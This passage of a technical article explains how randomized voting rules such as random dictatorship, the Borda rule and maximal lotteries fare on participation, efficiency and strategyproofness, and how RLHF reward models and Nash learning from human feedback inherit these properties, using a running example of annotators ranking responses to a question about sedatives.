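She prefers p to q, because q gives d three times in five. She narrowly prefers q to r, because q gives the better outcome with probability 10/25 and r with probability 9/25. She prefers r to p, because r gives b three times in five. Brandl and Brandt reply that such cycles are harmless if she can also choose mixtures. Here, she prefers none of the three lotteries to a mixture that uses p with probability 1/11 and q and r with probability 5/11 each. They add that expected utility also has problems, since experiments have repeatedly found people violating one of its central assumptions.

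Whether people's preferences form such cycles is unsettled. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, tested 100 participants on 11 sets of three gambles inspired by the paradox and reported apparent cycles. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objected that their tests could not properly separate cyclic preferences from a mixture of consistent ones. Butler (2020) replied in *Intransitive preferences or choice errors?* that Birnbaum's results generally supported the original evidence, but remained agnostic about the direction of any cycles. Pairwise comparison predicts cycles in a particular direction, so cycles alone would be weak support for it.

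A developer who can offer strong SD-participation keeps the promise to participants under both methods. Pairwise comparison never leaves two lotteries incomparable, and Aziz shows that for any such method, "abstaining is never better" and "joining is never worse" are the same condition. Strong SD-participation implies that condition, which in turn implies SD-participation.

The choice between pairwise comparison and stochastic dominance matters more for efficiency. Suppose three people rank caveats first, the full answer second and a refusal last. A fourth ranks the full answer first, caveats second and a refusal last, and a fifth ranks a refusal first, caveats second and the full answer last. Brandt and colleagues use rankings of this form to compare a lottery of 60 per cent caveats, 20 per cent full answer and 20 per cent refusal with caveats for certain. Under pairwise comparison, switching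 to caveats for certain helps the first three people and leaves the other two indifferent, so the lottery is inefficient. Under stochastic dominance the lottery is efficient, because the switch would remove the 20 per cent chance that each of the other two has of getting their favourite.

### Abstaining and lying

Participation concerns whether people gain by staying away, and strategyproofness concerns whether they gain by misreporting their preferences. Strong strategyproofness requires that person i always find f(R), the outcome when i ranks truthfully, at least as good as f(R′), the outcome when i submits a false ranking and nothing else changes. Weak strategyproofness requires only that i never strictly prefer f(R′) to f(R).

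A rule can have either property without the other. The Borda rule never leaves anyone worse off for taking part, but it can reward lying. Jean-Charles de Borda, after whom it is named, said that his scheme was "intended only for honest men". In the earlier example with five people, caveats beat the full answer by seven points to six. If one of the three people who rank the full answer first falsely puts caveats last, the two responses tie at six. If a coin toss breaks the tie, that person has an even chance of getting the full answer, which would have lost if they had ranked honestly.

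Conversely, a rule can be strategyproof and still give someone a reason to abstain. A developer could ignore the rankings and choose caveats if the number of participants is odd and a refusal if it is even. Lying would achieve nothing, but the sedative user might do better by abstaining. Such a rule is bizarre, and Aziz notes that under almost all reasonable rules, abstaining has the same effect as taking part and declaring oneself indifferent between all the options. Where the ballot allows this, abstaining amounts to falsely reporting indifference, and a strategyproof rule prevents people from gaining by it. Strategyproofness still doesn't give anyone a positive reason to join, since even the process with a single decisive adviser is strategyproof.

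Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer consider abstention arguably a more serious form of manipulation than lying, because it is easier to work out and people who would not lie may think it acceptable. They acknowledge the view that lying is worse because it tempts people to act immorally. Which matters more probably depends on who is taking part. A volunteer who thinks a consultation will backfire can ignore it. A paid annotator who wants to change the model's behaviour would lose her fee by abstaining, so she has more reason to misreport her preferences.

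## Which voting rules combine that guarantee with efficiency?

If every participant has a strict ranking, random dictatorship gives the strongest guarantee. This rule adopts the favourite response of one randomly chosen participant, so each response's chance of being adopted equals the share of participants who rank it first.

To see why joining always helps, suppose n people have ranked the responses and the sedative user then joins. With probability n/(n+1) the draw picks one of the others, and she faces the same lottery as if she had stayed away. With probability 1/(n+1) it picks her:

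f(R) = n/(n+1) × f(R₋ᵢ) + 1/(n+1) × (her favourite for certain).

Replacing part of a lottery with a voter's favourite outcome can't make the lottery worse for her, and it makes it strictly better unless her favourite was already certain. This guarantee is called very strong SD-participation.

The rule is also SD-efficient. Any lottery at least as good for everyone must give each person's favourite at least as much probability as the rule does. The favourites already share all the probability, so none can gain unless another loses, and the only lottery that qualifies is the rule's own.

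A process can therefore reward everyone who joins and still be efficient. However, random dictatorship uses only each participant's first choice, and it assumes that everyone has a single favourite. Rules that use more of the ranking provide only part of the guarantee.

### The Borda rule with random tie-breaking

The Borda rule counts every position on the ballot. If several responses share the highest score, the developer can pick one by an even lottery. Brandl and colleagues, in the paper that defined the three grades of participation, prove that this version satisfies strong SD-participation and SD-efficiency, even if participants rank some responses equally.

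The participation guarantee follows from the earlier argument for a single winner, because a new ballot can't help a response catch up with one the new voter prefers. Any response that can win once the sedative user joins is therefore at least as good for her as any that could have won without her.

To show that the rule is efficient, we can treat the Borda points as utilities, because they fit each person's ranking. If another lottery were SD-better for one person and at least as good for everyone else, its average total score would be higher. But the rule draws only from the responses with the highest total, so no lottery can have a higher average total. Brandl and colleagues note that both arguments work for any scoring rule that gives strictly fewer points for each lower position.

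The Borda rule fails the very strong grade because most ballots don't change the outcome. With three responses, one ballot can change the gap between two of them by at most two points, so a single new voter cannot overturn a three-point lead.

### Maximal lotteries

A developer who wants the Condorcet winner to win whenever there is one can use a maximal lottery, which Peter Fishburn proposed as a voting rule in 1984. The lottery comes from a game in which two advocates each put forward a response without knowing the other's choice. The advocate whose response wins the majority vote collects the margin from the other. If there is a Condorcet winner, both should put it forward. If the majorities form a cycle, any predictable choice can be beaten, as in rock-paper-scissors, so the advocates do best to choose at random with the probabilities given by the maximal lottery.

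To define this exactly, write g(x, y) for the number of people who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A lottery p is maximal if, for every lottery q,

Σ p(x)q(y)g(x, y) ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over all pairs of responses. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that such a lottery exists. With strict rankings and an odd number of voters, there is exactly one.

Maximal lotteries satisfy SD-participation, which Brandl and colleagues derive from a more general result in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*. Let φᵢ(p, q) be the probability that p gives person i the better outcome minus the probability that q does, so swapping p and q reverses the sign. The sum of φᵢ over a group is the group's total welfare from p relative to q. For the whole electorate N, this is the sum in the definition above, so a maximal lottery maximises welfare, measured by pairwise comparison.

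Now let p be the rule's lottery when everyone takes part and p′ its lottery when person i stays away. The proof takes four lines:

1. φ_N(p, p′) ≥ 0, because p maximises welfare for all participants.
2. φ_N₋ᵢ(p′, p) ≥ 0, because p′ maximises welfare for everyone except i.
3. φᵢ(p, p′) = φ_N(p, p′) − φ_N₋ᵢ(p, p′), because the total for N is a sum over people.
4. φᵢ(p, p′) = φ_N(p, p′) + φ_N₋ᵢ(p′, p) ≥ 0, because swapping the lotteries reverses the sign.

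So under pairwise comparison, joining is never worse than abstaining. Pairwise comparison agrees with stochastic dominance whenever stochastic dominance ranks two options, so abstaining is never better by that standard either. The same four-line argument works if φᵢ is a difference in expected utility, which also shows why scoring rules give people no reason to abstain.

The efficiency of maximal lotteries follows from their definition. If everyone found another lottery at least as good as the chosen one under pairwise comparison, and someone found it strictly better, the other lottery would be better for total welfare, so the chosen one would not be maximal.

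Moulin's theorem, which rules out participation for Condorcet rules that always name one winner, therefore does not extend to lotteries at this grade. Brandl and colleagues also prove a converse, that a Condorcet rule must return maximal lotteries if duplicating every participant never changes its result and no group ever reduces its own total welfare by joining. They point out that a cruder rule, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives every option an equal chance, still satisfies SD-participation. But this rule can select one option when everyone prefers another.

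Like the Borda rule, maximal lotteries have a counterpart in model training. Theirs is Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), an alternative to standard RLHF. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) describes NLHF as a two-player game like the one between the advocates.

### One newcomer under three rules

Suppose six people rank the responses to the sedative question as follows.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
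|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Full answer | Caveats | Refusal |
| 2 | Refusal | Full answer | Caveats |
| 2 | Caveats | Refusal | Full answer |

Each response has two first places, two second places and two last places, and the majorities form a cycle with equal margins. All three rules therefore give each response a probability of one third. The sedative user then joins and ranks the full answer first, caveats second and a refusal last.

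| Rule | Full answer | Caveats | Refusal | For the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda, random ties | 1 | 0 | 0 | Strictly better |
| Random dictatorship | 3/7 | 2/7 | 2/7 | Strictly better |
| Maximal lottery | 3/7 | 1/7 | 3/7 | Incomparable |

Under the Borda rule, her ballot breaks a three-way tie, and the full answer wins by eight points to seven and six. A ballot usually helps the voter less than this under Borda. An eighth person with the same ranking would not change the result, because the full answer is already certain to win. Under random dictatorship, that person would still raise the full answer's probability of winning from 3/7 to 1/2.

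When she votes, the maximal lottery makes both her favourite and her last choice more likely. In a three-way cycle, the probability of each response is proportional to the majority between the other two. Her ballot increases the majorities for the full answer over caveats and for caveats over a refusal from two to three. It cuts the majority for a refusal over the full answer from two to one, which lowers the probability of caveats.

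If she values the full answer at 1, a refusal at 0 and caveats at v, joining changes her expected utility by (2 − 4v)/21, so she loses whenever v is above 0.5. At v = 0.9, her expected utility falls from 0.63 to 0.56. Under pairwise comparison she is exactly indifferent, because each lottery has a one in three chance of giving her a better outcome than the other, so her case only just satisfies the theorem.

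A developer who chose maximal lotteries could not honestly tell this user that joining was safe.

### When participants are indifferent

Strict rankings are a strong assumption. The sedative user may not care which of two pharmacists' helplines a refusal mentions, and an annotator with no medical knowledge may have no preference between two dosing schedules. If the person picked at random has several favourites, that pick doesn't settle which response to adopt.

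Random serial dictatorship extends the idea. The developer puts the participants in a random order. The first narrows the options to her favourites, the second narrows those to the ones he likes best, and so on. If several options are left, the developer picks one at random, with equal chances.

The strongest guarantee still holds. Wherever the sedative user is inserted into a given order of the other participants, some set of options is left when her turn comes. The result would have come from that set anyway, but if she joins, it comes from the options in the set that she likes best. The result is therefore at least as good for her in every possible order. If she goes first, she is certain to get a favourite. Joining is therefore strictly better for her unless she was already certain of one.

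The rule is also ex post efficient. If everyone likes y at least as much as x and one person likes y more, nobody can remove y and keep x, and that person removes x if both are still there.

SD-efficiency does not survive. Brandl and colleagues work out the lottery for these four people, who each have two joint favourites:

| Person | Joint favourites | Third choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
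| 1 | a and d | b | c |
| 2 | b and c | a | d |
| 3 | a and c | b | d |
| 4 | b and d | a | c |

Random serial dictatorship gives a and b a probability of one third each, and c and d one sixth each. An even lottery between a and b would be strictly better for all four people, because each would keep the same 50 per cent chance of a favourite and lose the one-in-six risk of their last choice. The Borda rule produces this lottery, because a and b tie on seven points while c and d have five each.

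The exact probabilities in random serial dictatorship are also hard to compute when there are ties. The problem is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle, and nobody knows a fast method for that. But a developer can run the rule without these probabilities by drawing a single order of voters at random, and can estimate them by drawing many orders.

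The maximal recursive rule, which Aziz proposed in 2013, avoids the computational problem. Each participant has one point and divides it equally among those of her favourites that the most people also count as favourites. Each option gets a probability proportional to its points. The rule then finds the smallest sets of options on which people's favourites overlap, and repeats the procedure inside each set to divide up its probability. It stops when everyone is indifferent between the options left in a set. With strict rankings, each point goes to a single favourite, so the result is the same as random dictatorship.

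Aziz proves that the maximal recursive rule satisfies very strong SD-participation. A newcomer's point goes to her favourites, which raises their share of the probability unless they already had all of it. In later rounds, any probability that moves because of her goes to her favourites among the options in the set. A computer can find the lottery quickly, but the rule is not SD-efficient either. In the four-person example, it gives each option a probability of one quarter, so everyone is more likely to get their last choice than under random serial dictatorship.

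Brandl and colleagues asked in 2015 whether any rule combines very strong SD-participation with SD-efficiency when people may rank options as tied. Aziz repeated the question in 2016, and it still appears to be open. He tested one candidate, egalitarian simultaneous reservation, which gradually raises a guaranteed minimum probability for each person's favourites until none of these minimums can go higher. This rule is SD-efficient with ties, but it fails even strong SD-participation. In Aziz's example, with six people and eight options, one person's vote raises the chance of her favourites from 22 to 67 per cent, but also that of her last choice from 11 to 17 per cent.

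The table compares the four rules. "Ex post" means that the rule is ex post efficient but not SD-efficient.

| Rule | Grade of participation | Efficiency, strict rankings | Efficiency, ties allowed | Condorcet winner always wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Very strong | SD | Ex post | No |
| Maximal recursive rule | Very strong | SD | Ex post | No |
| Borda, random ties | Strong | SD | SD | No |
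| Maximal lottery | SD-participation only | SD | SD | Yes |

### How little SD-efficiency promises

Random dictatorship does well in the table when rankings are strict, but it can still produce results that every participant dislikes. Suppose 100 people rank the responses like this:

| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | Full answer | Caveats | Refusal |
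| 49 | Refusal | Caveats | Full answer |
| 1 | Caveats | Full answer | Refusal |
| 1 | Caveats | Refusal | Full answer |

Random dictatorship gives the full answer and the refusal a 49 per cent chance each, and caveats a 2 per cent chance. Suppose the 98 people who rank caveats second value them at 0.9, on a scale where their favourite is worth 1 and their last choice 0. The lottery is then worth about 0.51 to each of them, less than the 0.9 they would get from caveats for certain. The other two would get their favourite, so all 100 people would prefer caveats for certain, even though the lottery is SD-efficient.

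The developer can't tell this from the rankings. If the 98 people valued caveats at 0.1, the same lottery would be worth about 0.49 to them, and getting caveats for certain would be worth only 0.1. SD-efficiency rules out a lottery only if another would be an improvement under every set of utilities that fits the rankings, so it rules out a lottery in favour of a compromise only if nobody with those rankings could prefer the lottery.

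The Borda rule chooses caveats here, with 102 points against 99 for each of the other responses. The maximal lottery also chooses caveats, because they beat each of the others by 51 to 49. Both rules take into account the 98 second-place rankings for caveats, though the margins are narrow.

A developer can keep most of this advantage without giving up the strongest guarantee. Brandl and colleagues prove that if one ex post efficient rule satisfies very strong SD-participation and another satisfies strong SD-participation, any mixture of the two is ex post efficient and satisfies very strong SD-participation. The developer could use random dictatorship 1 per cent of the time and the Borda rule the other 99 per cent. In the example, the answer with caveats would then be chosen with a probability of just over 99 per cent.

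With strict rankings, this mixture is also SD-efficient. An SD-improvement would have to raise the average Borda score. Because it must be at least as good for everyone, it couldn't take probability from anyone's favourite, only from Borda winners that are nobody's favourite. These already have the highest score, so moving probability away from them couldn't raise the average. With ties, the mixture and random serial dictatorship both fail to be SD-efficient because the wasteful options keep some probability.

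The mixture meets the guarantee, but it rewards participation only slightly. If another person joined the 100 and ranked the full answer first, caveats second and a refusal last, the chance of a full answer would rise from 0.490 to 0.495 per cent.

### Combinations that no rule achieves

Several theorems rule out other combinations, and they differ in how much information the rule uses, how many options there are and whether people may rank options as tied. A "majorities only" rule depends only on which option wins each head-to-head comparison, not on by how much. A "margins only" rule depends only on the size of each majority. Both kinds treat all people and all options alike.

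| Kind of rule | Impossible combination | Options needed | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majorities only | Very strong SD-participation | 2 | Strict is enough |
| Majorities only | Strong SD-participation and unanimity | 4 | Strict is enough |
| Majorities only | SD-participation and ex post efficiency | 4 | Ties allowed |
| Margins only | Very strong SD-participation and unanimity | 2 | Strict is enough |
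| Condorcet rule | Strong SD-participation, from 12 voters | 4 | Strict is enough |
| Treats people and options alike | Efficiency and strict participation, both by pairwise comparison | 4 | Strict is enough |

Brandl and colleagues proved the first four results, and the proof for margins is especially short. Suppose the only options are a full answer and a refusal. If one person votes alone and prefers the full answer, unanimity makes the full answer certain, and it stays certain if a second person agrees. A third person who prefers a refusal then joins, and the margin falls from two to one. The margin is also one when the first person votes alone, so a rule that uses only margins must again make the full answer certain. The third person has gained nothing by taking part, even though the chance of a refusal could have risen. Random dictatorship avoids this because it counts first places,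 and would give a refusal one chance in three.

If unanimity is not required, a margins-only rule can satisfy the very strong grade, but it can be very inefficient. Brandl and colleagues give an example in which the probability of each option x is proportional to the sum of 2^g(x, y) over the other options y. If ten people all rank the full answer first, caveats second and a refusal last, this rule still gives caveats a probability of about one third.

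Brandt and colleagues, who also found the bound of 12 voters for Moulin's theorem, proved the result on Condorcet rules. They reduce the problem for lotteries to one about sets by considering only which options have positive probability. Under strong SD-participation, a newcomer's best and worst possible outcomes must each be at least as good as they were before she joined. These two conditions are enough to repeat their argument for single winners. A suitable Condorcet rule exists for four options and at most 11 voters. With four or more options and enough voters, however, no Condorcet rule can guarantee that joining is never worse, so this failure is not specific to maximal lotteries.

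Brandt and colleagues proved the last result in the table in their work on pairwise comparison. Strict participation here means that joining makes a person strictly better off under pairwise comparison whenever an improvement is possible. The efficiency requirement is attractive because it would have ruled out random dictatorship's lottery in the example with 100 people. Under pairwise comparison, 98 of them are indifferent between that lottery and getting caveats for certain, and the other two prefer caveats.

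Their proof uses four options, a, b, c and d, and begins with ten people. Six rank a first, one for each possible order of the other three. Two rank b first and a second, and two rank c first and a second, with the remaining options in either order.

- Since b and c have equal support, a rule that treats people and options alike must give them the same probability. Any such lottery other than a for certain is inefficient, so a is certain.
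- An eleventh person joins who ranks the options d, a, b, c. Strict participation requires that she gain, so d must now be more likely than b and c put together.
- A twelfth person joins who ranks them d, a, c, b. The options b, c and d now have equal support, and efficiency again makes a certain.

The twelfth person would have been better off not taking part. She prefers d to a, and without her the lottery would have been more likely to pick d than to pick b or c.

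With three options the conflict disappears, and Brandt and colleagues construct a rule that satisfies both conditions and very strong SD-participation. If exactly one option is nobody's last choice, the rule removes whichever of the other two fewer voters rank first, or both if they are tied, and applies random dictatorship to what is left. Otherwise it uses ordinary random dictatorship.

In practice, few developers would want a model's behaviour to depend as heavily on one ballot as it can under this rule. In the example with 100 people, the rule deletes both the full answer and the refusal, so it chooses caveats with certainty. If one more person joins and ranks the full answer first, caveats second and a refusal last, the rule deletes only the refusal, and the probability of a full answer rises from zero to 50 in 101. That change does give the person a reason to join.

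### Strategyproofness costs more

Random dictatorship also gives nobody a reason to lie, since a ballot matters only if the draw picks it, and then the voter gets whatever she put first. Allan Gibbard proved in 1977 that with strict rankings and three or more options, it is the only rule that is ex post efficient, treats everyone alike and satisfies strong strategyproofness. A developer who wants strong strategyproofness must therefore accept that random dictatorship treats compromises poorly, but the mixture with the Borda rule is enough for one who only wants to give people a reason to join.

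The difference is greater when people may rank options as tied. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong, 2015) shows that no extension of random dictatorship keeps both efficiency and strategyproofness, even if strategyproofness is weakened considerably. The computer-aided theorem of Brandl and colleagues extends this to all rules that treat all people alike and all options alike. Participation does not conflict with efficiency in this way, because the Borda rule with random tie-breaking satisfies both strong SD-participation and SD-efficiency, with or without ties.

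Maximal lotteries show the same contrast. In an example from Brandt and colleagues' work on pairwise comparison, two people rank the full answer first, caveats second and a refusal last. Two others rank caveats first, a refusal second and the full answer last, and the fifth ranks a refusal first, the full answer second and caveats last. The maximal lottery gives the full answer 60 per cent and the other responses 20 per cent each. If one of the two people who rank the full answer last copies the fifth person's ballot, the full answer falls to 20 per cent and a refusal rises to 60. Lying therefore gives her a strictly better result by stochastic dominance, whereas she could never gain in this sense by staying away.

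*Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) examines what voting rules can achieve when the only requirement on incentives is that lying is never surely better than voting honestly. Some Condorcet rules meet this requirement and come close to ex post efficiency. With strict rankings, no Condorcet rule that always randomises evenly over a set of winners can meet it and be fully ex post efficient. The paper conjectures that this is also true of Condorcet rules that use other lotteries. Its results are considerably more negative when rankings can include ties.

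*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extends the problem to model training. In its setup, k annotators each compare n pairs of responses. Each annotator has her own reward function, a weighted sum of known features of the response, and may answer as though her weights were different. The developer wants to maximise the annotators' average reward. The group of annotators is fixed, so the results cover lying but not abstention.

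They show that two existing methods for learning from annotators who disagree are not strategyproof. In the worst case, a single annotator can ruin the result for everyone. In their example, one annotator disagrees strongly with all the others and pretends to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody. The training method uses her exaggerated answers without correction, which gives her far more influence than the others.

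Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of annotators. Random dictatorship, which picks one annotator at random and chooses their favourite, shows how a loss of this size can arise. Suppose each of 100 annotators values their own favourite at 1, the other 99 favourites at 0, and a shared compromise at 0.9. Random dictatorship then gives an average reward of 0.01, which is 90 times lower than the compromise would give. Annotators who mostly agree would lose much less.

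The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. It estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median for each feature, so an annotator who is already above the median gains nothing by exaggerating further. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the most pessimistic estimate that fits the data. The possible gain from lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes.

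This result assumes that the developer can adjust every feature of the model's average behaviour independently of the others. That is doubtful for the sedative question, where a response can't contain a complete dosing schedule and also leave out all the doses. The method also needs a lot of data. One part of the bound on its loss falls as the number of annotators grows, but another part is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of comparisons from each. To keep that second part constant while going from 100 annotators to 1,000, the developer would need 100 times as many comparisons from each annotator.

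## Do the methods used to train AI models keep the guarantee?

Standard RLHF can guarantee that joining the process never makes anyone worse off, but only under conditions that ordinary training rarely meets. The guarantee rests on a theorem that a reward model ranks responses as the Borda rule would if it can give each response any score.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

Suppose annotators compare pairs of responses to one prompt, and the developer draws both responses from the same pool. Let D(z) be response z's share of the pool, P(y ≻ z) the proportion of annotators who prefer y to z, and σ(t) the Bradley–Terry formula, 1/(1 + e^(−t)). The developer fits the reward model by choosing the rewards r that minimise

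−Σ D(y) D(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where the sum runs over all pairs. The total is small when the fitted model gives high probabilities to the choices people actually made.

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each reward is zero. For every response y, this gives

Σ D(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ D(z) P(y ≻ z),

where both sums run over z. The left side is the win rate that the model predicts for y against a random opponent from the pool, and the right side is its actual win rate. The left side rises with r(y), and it is the same rising function for every response, because all of them face the same opponents. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher win rate. If all responses are equally common in the pool, the win rate is the Borda score on a different scale. Halpern and colleagues give this proof and trace its central equation to a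 1929 paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo.

Suppose that everyone judges every pair and that the model always returns the response with the highest reward, choosing among tied responses with equal probability. Training then amounts to the Borda rule with random tie-breaking, which satisfies strong SD-participation and SD-efficiency.

Both properties still hold when some responses are more common in the pool than others. A ballot then gives each response points according to how much of the pool it outranks, so a response the voter likes better still gets more points. But the mix of responses in the pool can change which one wins. In the earlier example, three people rank the full answer first and caveats second, and two rank caveats first and the full answer last. If the three responses are equally common, caveats have a win rate of 63 per cent and the full answer has 57 per cent. If refusals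 make up only a tenth of the pool and the other two responses share the rest equally, the full answer leads by 55.5 per cent to 50.5.

This matters because developers usually generate the pool with a language model, which may produce many paraphrases of one answer and few of another. Halpern and colleagues describe a 2025 fix by Ariel Procaccia and others that gives less weight to responses with many near-copies. The developer still has to decide which responses count as near-copies.

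### When annotators judge only some pairs

Annotators rarely judge every pair of responses, and when they don't, a truthful answer about one pair can work against the annotator who gives it. In an example with invented numbers, ten annotators have already compared each pair when the sedative user joins. She ranks the full answer first, the answer with caveats second and a refusal last. The developer asks her to compare only the answer with caveats and the refusal, and she picks the answer with caveats.

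| Pair | Before she joins | After |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer v. caveats | 5–5 | 5–5 |
| Full answer v. refusal | 8–2 | 8–2 |
| Caveats v. refusal | 8–2 | 9–2 |

With the refusal's reward set at zero, the full answer and caveats both have a reward of 1.39 before she joins. Her answer raises caveats to 1.46 and the full answer to 1.43. Because each response has a single score, an extra win for caveats over a refusal also raises caveats relative to the full answer. The model would have chosen evenly between the two without her, but now it always returns caveats. This is strictly worse for her by stochastic dominance, so even the weakest grade of participation fails.

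The full answer lost only because the developer did not ask her about all three pairs. If the developer had, the full answer would have won, with 15 wins to 14 for caveats.

Drawing her question at random helps on average in this example, because two of the three possible questions would make the full answer win. But it would not always help. If the full answer had already beaten a refusal by 9–2 rather than 8–2, it would be in the lead, and she would be certain to get her favourite by staying away. If she joined and drew the question about caveats and a refusal, her answer would create an exact tie. Joining would therefore lower her chance of the full answer from 100 per cent to about 83.

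These losses occur only when there is a near tie. With 10,000 comparisons of each pair instead of ten, her answer would change the rewards by roughly a thousandth as much. The risk to any one annotator is therefore small, as with the no-show paradox in large elections, but a developer who uses partial ballots can't guarantee that it is zero.

### When the model samples its answers

RLHF's idealised solution samples responses, weighting each one's original probability by e^(βr), where r is its reward, so a larger β favours high rewards more strongly. If the three responses in the table were equally likely at first and β = 1, the user's answer lowers the chance of the full answer from 44.4 to 44.1 per cent and the chance of a refusal from 11.1 to 10.5 per cent. On a scale where a refusal is worth 0 and the full answer 1, she loses only if she values the answer with caveats below about 0.38.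 With β = 10, the chance of the full answer falls from 50 to 43 per cent and the chance of a refusal is below one in a million either way, so she loses at almost any value she places on the answer with caveats.

Sampling also creates a problem that full rankings don't solve. Suppose eight people rank the full answer first, a refusal second and caveats last, while two have the reverse ranking. The sedative user then joins and ranks the full answer first, caveats second and a refusal last. Because most of the others put caveats last, her ballot shrinks the reward gap between the full answer and caveats from 1.94 to 1.91. Suppose also that the original model refused 1 per cent of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two responses. With β = 1, her ballot lowers the chance of a full answer from 86.9 to 86.6 per cent and the chance of a refusal from 0.66 to 0.54 per cent. Whether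 she gains depends on her utilities, so strong SD-participation fails.

With only two responses, sampling does better than always returning the winner, because a participant's vote raises her favourite's share of the choices, and therefore its probability, whatever the value of β. If β = 1 and the original model gave both responses equal probability, each response's probability equals its share of the votes, as under random dictatorship.

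*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues, 2026) extends this connection. The result assumes that people's utilities are weighted sums of known features, and that the model chooses between two options at a time with the probabilities the reward model predicts. If the questions in training match those in use, the model has the same average effect on everyone's welfare as picking an annotator at random for each question and following their answer. When annotators always pick the option they prefer and the same group answers every question, this is random dictatorship, and anyone who joins moves the average towards her own ideal.

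Real annotators don't always choose the answer they prefer. Suppose 99 of 100 earlier choices favoured the full answer, and a new annotator also prefers it but picks it only seven times in ten. On average, her honest choice lowers the full answer's share of all choices.

For more than two responses, a developer could sample each one in proportion to its Borda score. With three responses, a newcomer's ballot alone would give her favourite a two-thirds chance, her second choice one-third and her last choice zero. No collection of ballots can produce a lottery she likes better, so adding her ballot never hurts her, and it strictly helps unless everyone already ranks the responses as she does. But the method is inefficient. Even if all participants ranked the full answer first and caveats second, the model would give caveats a third of the time.

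### Majority-vote labels

Some developers collect several judgments on a pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems do this, treating the minority's answers as noise. Each pair then counts as one win for one response, so ranking responses by win rate is the same as using Copeland's rule, which ranks them by how many rivals they beat.

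A small case shows the damage. Four people rank four responses, including a referral to a pharmacist:

| Person | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | Referral, refusal, caveats, full answer |
| 2 | Full answer, referral, refusal, caveats |
| 3 | Caveats, full answer, referral, refusal |
| 4 | Caveats, full answer, refusal, referral |

If a tied pair counts as half a win for each side, the full answer and the answer with caveats lead with two wins each. The sedative user then joins and ranks the full answer first, the answer with caveats second, a referral third and a refusal last. Her ballot breaks two ties in favour of the answer with caveats, which now beats every rival, so her favourite's chance of winning falls from one half to zero.

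If the developer had kept the individual judgments, the same ballot would have helped her. Before she voted, the full answer and caveats would have been tied at seven Borda points each, and her ballot would have put the full answer ahead by ten to nine.

Another rule that uses only majorities would not fix this, because no such rule satisfies both strong SD-participation and unanimity when there are four or more responses. But the problem is easy to fix, because a developer who takes a majority vote already has the individual answers.

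### When the reward model is too simple

The Borda theorem assumes that each response can have any score. In practice, one network scores every response to every prompt, so changing its parameters to suit one comparison also changes the scores of other responses. In 2024 Luise Ge and colleagues proved that this can break Pareto efficiency in linear reward models, which score a response by a weighted sum of its features. Even when everyone prefers one response to another, the fitted model can rank them the other way round.

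In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) use a small example to explain how this happens. The example can be adapted to the sedative question. Suppose the reward model uses only two features of each response.

| Response | Encouragement to taper alone | Practical support |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 2 | 1 |
| Full answer with a helpline number | 1.99 | 1.02 |
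| Caveats | 1 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

Eight people want both features and weigh them equally. The other two want as little encouragement as possible and don't care about support. All ten therefore prefer the full answer with the number to the one without it. If all ten judge every pair of answers, the best-fitting weights are about 1.0 for encouragement and −0.2 for support. The full answer without the number gets the highest reward, so a model that returns the highest-reward answer will never include the number.

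The failure arises because people disagree about every other pair. Large weights would make the fitted model too confident about those disputed comparisons, so fitting limits the size of the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget, in which common comparisons and those between very different responses take priority. The unanimous comparison is between two nearly identical responses, so getting it wrong worsens the overall fit only slightly.

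A more flexible reward model does not necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the failure can persist when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and limits on its parameters. For degree d, their example uses three people and d(d + 1) + 2 responses, so it needs more responses as the degree rises. When they treat written principles as the voters, a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another could receive the higher reward.

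Their repair changes the data instead of the model. Under some further assumptions, linear reward models become Pareto efficient again if the compared responses differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. No real dataset looks like this, but a developer could move closer to it by choosing or reweighting comparisons. Ge and colleagues instead replaced the usual fitting step with a voting rule adapted to linear rewards.

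None of these results concerns participation, which can also fail when the reward model is too simple. Suppose it can't distinguish two good versions of the full answer from a third that gives a wrong dose, so it scores all three alike. The sedative user ranks the two good versions first and second, caveats third and the wrong dose last. Her ballot gives the shared score two wins and one loss against caveats. If caveats led by a single comparison before she voted, all four responses now tie. She was certain to get caveats if she didn't vote, but by voting she has a one in four chance of getting the wrong dose.

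### Nash learning

In Nash learning from human feedback, the developer trains the model so that its responses win at least half of all comparisons against those of any rival model, without giving each response a single score. Let W(a, b) be the proportion of people who prefer a to b, plus half the proportion who are indifferent. The developer tries to find the lottery over responses whose lowest average W against any rival response is as high as possible.

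*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proves that the result is a maximal lottery. The majority margin between a and b, as a proportion of all voters, is 2W(a, b) − 1. Doubling W and subtracting one doesn't change which lottery does best, so W and the margin give the same solution. The proof also works for recorded choices if indifferent annotators pick at random.

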